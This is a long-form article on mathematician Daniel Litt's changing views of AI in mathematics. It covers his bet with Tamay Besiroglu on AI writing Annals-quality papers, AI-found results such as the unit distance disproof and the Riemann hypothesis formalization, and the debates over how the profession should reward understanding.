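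Litt added that some or all of these obstacles might be overcome soon, or might have been already. He warned against reading too much into recent progress, which he also called amazing.

He was also tracking worthless papers on a subject closer to his own work, the Hodge conjecture. This million-dollar Millennium Prize problem is, roughly, the claim that Hodge theory can detect which cohomology classes of a variety come from its subvarieties. Litt told Epoch AI that the conjecture used to be safe from cranks because they couldn't write anything comprehensible about it. Language models changed that, and by the summer of 2025 he had publicly identified four such papers, all posted within a month on the preprint site arXiv. Woit (2025), in *Various and Sundry*, complained that two weeks later there was no sign that arXiv would do anything about them.

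Litt then counted 12 or 13 papers in September and October 2025 in arXiv's algebraic geometry section with "Hodge conjecture" in the title or abstract. By his account, all but one were nonsense, and about six authors had posted such papers more than once. He acknowledged that he was judging by style and couldn't prove that language models had written them. The count covers only one famous problem, which is likely to attract more bad papers than most, so it doesn't show how common such papers are in mathematics generally.

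The time it took to check the papers worried him more than their number. He used to spot nonsense in about ten seconds, but now it took a few minutes. The worst papers had reasonable, interesting introductions, and he had to read to the middle to find statements that made no sense. He could imagine a graduate student getting stuck on one step and filling it with a model's false proof, which would make the paper 99% correct but worthless. But he also hoped that models would help check papers.

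Others have called Litt both a skeptic and an enthusiast, and the same interview supports both descriptions. He doubted AI had raised mathematicians' productivity by more than a percent or two, and suspected people were misreporting how much it helped them. He also said models basically always failed when asked to find interesting examples in algebraic geometry. Yet he thought automating this kind of search would be "a really big deal", even if the models were weaker than a typical professional. Some of the projects he is proudest of began when he noticed a curious example in the literature.

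### The unit distance problem

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved Paul Erdős's famous unit distance conjecture. Before the announcement, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney of OpenAI had asked Litt to check the proof. He and eight other mathematicians then wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which gives a simplified proof followed by comments from each of them.

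Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points evenly spaced along a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with well-chosen spacing gives slightly more, about n^(1+c/log log n) for some constant c, but this exponent approaches 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount as n grows. The model found arbitrarily large sets of points that do, with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances for a fixed ε > 0. In the simplified proof, ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any positive value refutes the conjecture.

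The construction treats points in the plane as complex numbers. Two points are one unit apart if their difference has absolute value 1, as (3 + 4i)/5 does. A grid with spacing 1/5 contains 12 numbers of absolute value 1, and a grid with spacing 1/65 contains 36, because 65 has two suitable prime factors, 5 and 13. Erdős's grids use more and more primes, but a finer grid also has more points, and this cancels most of the gain.

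The model instead kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. It replaced the fractions a + bi with number fields of higher and higher degree, in which a single prime such as 101 can split into more and more factors. These factors supply exponentially many numbers of absolute value 1. The fields must not become too complicated as their degree grows. Work by Golod and Shafarevich had already shown that infinite towers of such fields exist.

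OpenAI came to Litt because he knew this part of number theory. He soon convinced himself that the proof was correct, and he found it "quite clever and natural". He then spent much of the following weekend on possible improvements and variants. In Alon and colleagues, he called it the first result produced autonomously by an AI (without mathematical guidance from a person) that he found "exciting in itself, as opposed to as a leading indicator". He told *Scientific American* much the same. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation if a human had submitted it.

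Litt asked why everyone had missed a fairly short solution to a well-known problem. He knew of only a few similar cases, such as Zeev Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture. One possible reason was that people had come to believe, wrongly, that Erdős was right. Another was that the solution needed ideas from a field most of them didn't know. If the second reason was correct, he wrote, mathematicians should feel some discomfort, because the incentives to specialize had led them to miss good science.

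His coauthors' comments mostly support this. Gowers had thought a little about the problem and never considered trying to disprove it. Melanie Matchett Wood believed that the experts who wrote the companion paper could have found a counterexample with similar effort, but would have had no particular reason to try without the AI's proof.

The experience of Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist, doesn't fit so well. He had briefly looked for a counterexample using number fields, but only ones of bounded degree. He thought of letting the degree grow but found the idea "very scary" because such attempts are hard to keep track of and often fail. Will Sawin explained that nothing suggested this approach would work, because fixing any number field and letting the grid grow gives Erdős's original bound again. So the solution also took a willingness to persist with an unpromising approach, which Tsimerman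 thought might be an advantage of AI.

Litt saw a different advantage in the number of problems AI can attempt. A mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply, whereas the best autonomous AI results had come from working through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. He expected this approach to turn up more overlooked solutions, but was less sure about algebraic and arithmetic geometry, where well-known problems usually need new theory rather than a clever argument. He wrote that AI had made little difference in those fields so far, but he didn't expect that to last long.

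## The bet on AI mathematics and his proposals for the profession

The bet came out of a thread on X that Litt began on March 9, 2025, to mock inflated claims about AI. He joked that AI would do your job, smell flowers for you and finally "be the flower too". In the discussion that followed, he said models would probably be doing high-quality mathematical research within a couple of decades. Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, thought it would happen sooner and proposed a bet.

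### The terms

Besiroglu staked $250 and Litt staked $750, according to Be Giant. At these three-to-one odds, the bet was worth taking for Litt only if he thought AI had less than a 25% chance of succeeding. If he thought the chance was 10%, for example, he could expect to gain $150 (0.9 × $250 − 0.1 × $750).

*Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* (Besiroglu, 2025) set out the terms for a public prediction market on the same question. The best AI models of March 2030 had to be able to write number theory papers as good as those in *Annals* in 2025, without detailed mathematical guidance and with no more than $100,000 of computing per paper. That limit was Litt's rough estimate of what it costs to have a top mathematician produce an *Annals* paper. Litt would judge the outcome, although he had money on one side. He said he would lean towards Besiroglu if it was unclear.

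Litt wanted to see a repeatable ability, so a single paper would not be enough to win the bet. He didn't want AI to win by finding one strange counterexample to a major conjecture, so the unit distance result of May 2026 could not have settled the bet alone. But he allowed an exception for something as big as an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The bet was a personal one between Litt and Besiroglu, a cofounder of Mechanize, which builds environments for training AI models. Epoch AI later interviewed Litt about the bet but was not a party to it.

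### Where they disagreed

Litt thought it "quite likely" that AI would be involved in an *Annals*-level paper by 2030, but "quite unlikely" that it would produce one on its own. He and Besiroglu disagreed about how autonomous AI would be, not about whether it would be useful.

The best argument for Besiroglu's side starts from Litt's own view that the models already knew far more mathematics than any person, and that a human who knew all of it would almost certainly be doing very good work. The models weren't doing such work, so they had to be missing some skills. If those skills were easy to add, or if enough knowledge could make up for their absence, Besiroglu would win. One trader on the market suggested another way he could win, in which AI would find a construction that mathematicians had thought impossible and then write up its consequences. The later unit distance result was much like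 this.

Litt thought the skills that models still lacked were the hard part. In January 2026 he told Epoch AI that long tasks were still the biggest obstacle, since models could not do anything that takes a person six months. His own research showed why time matters. He heard about a problem in a 2016 talk, failed to solve it, and then solved it in 2024 using a result from 2023.

He had also not seen a model invent a technique, make an interesting new definition or build a theory. He wasn't sure this was a separate obstacle, because a new technique may just be a hundred old ones combined over many months.

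Litt's most specific argument started from how mathematicians learn about a new object, which is by playing with it until they "make friends with it", as he put it. Peter Scholze, for example, was developing a theory of a new kind of space called Gestalten. A model could look up Scholze's paper, but Litt thought it would need a whole new round of training to acquire the intuition that a person picks up over time. That would make AI much more expensive than a mathematician for problems about new objects.

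By then Litt had also decided that the bet was a poor measure of what interested him. He had meant it as a stand-in for whether models would be better than top mathematicians at research in general. But some mathematicians publish in *Annals* about once a year. Litt had done so once, and he was still proving theorems that they hadn't. An AI might likewise write excellent papers of certain kinds and leave plenty of mathematics for everyone else.

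### From 25% to a concession

In the January interview, Litt first said that 25% felt a little low, then settled on about 25% or slightly more. One of the interviewers recalled that Besiroglu had also moved towards Litt's position. Litt was more confident about the longer term, and thought automated systems would very likely have advantages over people in many areas of mathematics within 15 or 20 years.

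He was more cautious about the Millennium Prize problems, expecting at most one to be solved in the next ten years, and none by an AI working autonomously. He put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in that time, with or without AI, at 15%. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that governs the distribution of the prime numbers. André Weil had proved an analogue for curves over finite fields, and Litt thought a proof of the original should look like Weil's, if someone could work out how to adapt the steps to the integers. Progress in AI had barely changed his estimate, because the tasks it could help with didn't seem to be the main bottlenecks.

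In February, the First Proof challenge gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level questions with their models. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that the models solved more than half, with varying levels of autonomy. Litt responded on February 20 with a blog essay, "Mathematics in the Library of Babel", in which he wrote that he now expected to lose the bet. In a passage that Marginal Revolution quoted, he said he had misjudged what existing models could do, let alone future ones, and that this had shown more in the mood of his comments than in their content. He also thought it "very likely that this technology is bigger than the computer".

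The title comes from Jorge Luis Borges's story about a library of every possible book. Litt imagined a library of proofs generated by superintelligent AI, and he was optimistic about what mathematicians would do with it. He expected to be doing the best work of his life in five years, thanks to the new tools. He doubted that research had any mystical part that machines could not do, but he was unsure how well models could find the analogies and philosophies that guide human mathematicians.

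On August 1 OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had solved ten problems whose main results had not advanced for at least a decade. The company said each solution cost less than $2,000, a fiftieth of the limit in the bet. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

Litt conceded within days, less than 18 months after making the bet and more than three years before the deadline. He told Be Giant that what he had bet against "still has not happened", but that he expected it very soon.

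His explanation closely matches the argument for Besiroglu's side. The missing skills had been much easier to add than he expected, and some had proved unnecessary because the models are so far ahead of people in other ways. He had also assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, though he was already doubting this in January. Instead, the models' best work covered "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do.

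### Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The proof shows that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid to infinite speed. Live Science reported that month, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours.

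How much the agents depended on people is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Even if Buckmaster is right about where the method came from, the agents did a great deal by themselves. That makes it hard to defend Litt's forecast, made about eight months earlier, that no AI would solve a Millennium problem autonomously within ten years.

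On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, and Alpöge also announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean code. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) reports that two organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the next day that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis.

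*AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) reports that Alpöge wrote that he had discovered the proof "working with Claude". Because a professional mathematician took part, the result doesn't clearly count against Litt's forecast about autonomous solutions. It does count against the 15% probability he gave. If you spread that probability evenly over ten years, only about 1.3 percentage points fall in the ten months the proof took.

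One event can't show that a probability was wrong, and Litt was hardly alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that forecasters a week earlier still expected the proof in 2035. Litt's clearer mistake was thinking that progress in AI had little bearing on the question.

These results make the concession look better than it did in August. In May 2025 Litt had told traders on the prediction market that the bet should go to Besiroglu if an AI autonomously proved "the Riemann hypothesis or something". The Navier–Stokes solution plausibly qualifies, although it isn't number theory. Five days after OpenAI published it, Litt wrote that AI systems were "autonomously resolving major open questions". He found it hard to imagine the trend continuing for another year, but expected it to.

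Alpöge released the Riemann proof as code, without a traditional paper in English (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Hadari and Koberda ask what mathematicians had gained when the proof was certified. Certification gave mathematicians good grounds for accepting the theorem, but it did not by itself explain why the argument works. Litt had been worrying about this gap since the summer.

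### "The End of Mathematics"

In August OpenAI hosted a summit on the future of mathematics, where Sébastien Bubeck asked Litt to describe a future that everyone would like to avoid. The participants took as a premise that AI would become robustly superhuman at mathematics. In his talk, published as *The End of Mathematics* (2026), Litt told a story in which progress stalls anyway. He described it as a picture of where some existing trends might lead, not a prediction.

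The number of combinatorics papers on arXiv was rising steeply. On MathOverflow, a site where researchers ask each other questions, the numbers of questions and answers had been falling faster since the start of 2025. People using AI were also solving the same problems. Three groups found very similar proofs of Feige's 1/e conjecture, a statement about sums of random variables, at almost the same time. Anthropic's Fable model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and after Alpöge posted it, an OpenAI model reproduced it. Litt thought this duplicated work was worth little more to mathematics than the cost of the computing, plus a hint that existing models could solve the problem.

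Litt imagined that in 2027 universities would still reward people for papers and theorems. The best strategy for a young mathematician would be to play "the slot machine for conjectures". They could ask a coding agent to choose conjectures, resolve them and check the work, producing several short papers a day. They would learn nothing from this, and neither they nor anyone else would read much of what they published.

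Such rewards would also discourage people from talking to each other. If a model can reconstruct a paper from a few key ideas, or supply the last step of a project that took someone years, it is risky to discuss unfinished work. Several colleagues had already told Litt they were unwilling to.

In Litt's scenario for 2028, formalization takes little effort and models repair many errors in the literature. He sees no reason why models couldn't also check that the formal definitions and statements are correct, a task many people think will still require humans. He is more concerned that a formal proof can differ from the English text in ways that readers don't notice. They could then trust the statement of an old theorem but not the ideas in the paper. From 2029 the models also build theories and pose conjectures, and it is no longer clear who is engaging with the results or how anyone trains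 the next generation of mathematicians.

Evidence supports the early part of this story, and more soon followed. In October OpenAI released over 700 manuscripts on nearly 400 families of problems in one day, far more than mathematicians could absorb quickly. The later part depends on universities continuing to reward theorems long after they become easy to produce. Litt expects universities to adapt, but thinks stagnation is a plausible result if they don't.

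### "A beginning for mathematics"

A month after the talk, Litt published a more hopeful companion to it, *A beginning for mathematics* (2026). He writes that the two goals of mathematics are to produce and understand high-quality mathematics and to produce high-quality mathematicians. In practice, the profession has pursued both goals mainly by proving theorems.

Litt uses a thought experiment to argue that theorems are not the goal of mathematics. A computer could start from the axioms of set theory and apply the rules of deduction forever, without regard to meaning, proving theorem after theorem. If it also listed every possible statement as a conjecture, it would resolve open problems too, but nobody would think it was doing what mathematicians want to do.

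Litt then supposes that the machine is clever enough to understand its results, explain them beautifully, and concentrate on questions that people find interesting. He argues that human mathematicians would still be needed, because the machine would not in itself produce human understanding of its answers. They would be needed even more than before, since there would be so much more to understand. This argument only works if people value human understanding for its own sake and someone is willing to pay for it. Litt had warned in August that funders might not see the opportunity.

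He assumes in the essay that superhuman AI is coming soon, but says his proposed reforms need only a weaker premise, that producing mathematical text is becoming disconnected from understanding it. The central point, as Hadari and Koberda summarize it, is that institutions have treated mathematical text as a sign of both progress in the subject and the author's expertise, and now have to separate the two. A correct paper could still add to mathematics, but it would no longer be enough to show that its author deserved a doctorate or a job.

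Litt would like to keep learning seminars, chance conversations that spark an idea, and students who knock on a professor's door to talk about mathematics. He is much less attached to journals, peer review and arXiv in their present form, and criticizes some of his own earlier writing for focusing on institutions instead of values. Existing AI systems can produce fairly good results for a few dollars, so he calls it "absurd" to think the current arrangements could survive.

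He also advises against rewarding mathematicians for whatever AI still does badly, such as building theories, asking questions or writing expositions. Universities change more slowly than models improve, so he would rather plan now for AI that does all of this well and adjust later if the models remain weak at something.

This bears on a proposal by Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) argues that universities should give "motivated explanations" the kind of credit they have given to proofs of open problems. He argues this because explanation is closer to the real goal of mathematics, not because AI is bad at it, so Litt's objection doesn't apply directly. But once models explain things well, a good explanation will be as weak a sign of its author's understanding as a proof is.

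Measuring understanding is a harder problem. The economist Robin Hanson proposed giving jobs and status to people who fill gaps in the understanding of theorems that AI has proved. As *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) recounts, Hanson withdrew the idea within hours, because mathematicians would find it much harder to agree on who had filled a gap than on who had proved a theorem. Any plan to stop rewarding theorems, including Litt's, faces the same problem.

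Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, offer a partial answer. They would rely more on talks, discussion, oral exams and mentoring in hiring and graduate education, instead of judging by papers alone. This is slower than counting papers, but it tests the person rather than the text. Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, asks committees to state in this year's job listings which activities they will value. Litt's proposals also found support among researchers who use AI heavily. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) favors policy changes, for which it refers readers to his essay and a post by Gowers.

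### Mathematicians who oppose the AI companies' conduct

In September 2026 mathematicians circulated the *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, which asked Caltech to suspend a contest planned for October 30. Participants would have forty hours to work on open problems by prompting language models, with $2 million in credits from Anthropic and OpenAI. Peter Scholze was an early signatory.

They accused the companies of using research mathematics as advertising, rushing to announce results and leaving mathematicians to check them without pay or credit. They also feared that the contest would produce careless papers and harm the reputations of participating students. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) raises similar concerns about publicity and incentives, and adds that models often fail to cite the human work they draw on.

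Litt shares several of the signatories' worries. He thinks that companies and their users duplicate each other's work, that people publish far more than anyone reads, and that AI results can take the last step away from mathematicians who did most of the work. He says that many of AI's detractors share his view of the likely future. He would also accept the claim in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that writing a paper is an irreplaceable step in understanding it. But the essay also argues that papers produced without such understanding have little mathematical value to people, even if they prove important propositions. Litt thinks that a machine's answers can be valuable and that the remaining work is to understand them.

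He also disagrees with the signatories about what AI can do. They called the claim that AI can solve conjectures faster than mathematicians "empirically dubious". That judgment was already hard to defend in September and became harder to defend in November.

Litt's main disagreement is about the cause of the trouble, which he attributes to the technology itself. He writes that "the basic issue is not the labs' behavior, ethical or not." Some mathematicians hope the companies will lose interest in mathematics, or that a financial bubble will burst and things will return to normal. Litt thinks the profession needs a plan that works even if neither happens.

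Terence Tao has proposed one way for mathematicians to set their own terms. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* reports that he would treat a proof as incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even if a computer has verified it, and would not publish a result unless its authors can give a clear expert-level talk on it. This rule would protect understanding by restricting what gets published, but Litt doubts that the journal system can survive in anything like its present form.

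Sussman (2026), in *Only Anatevka*, comes closer to Litt's position. The Mathathon letter warned that mathematicians might be "forced to abruptly abort" projects when an AI proved the same result first, even if their own approach might bring new insight. Sussman asked who would be forcing them, and argued that if mathematicians value understanding as much as they say, a second proof that explains more should still be worth finishing, and that it is up to them, not the AI companies, to reward it.
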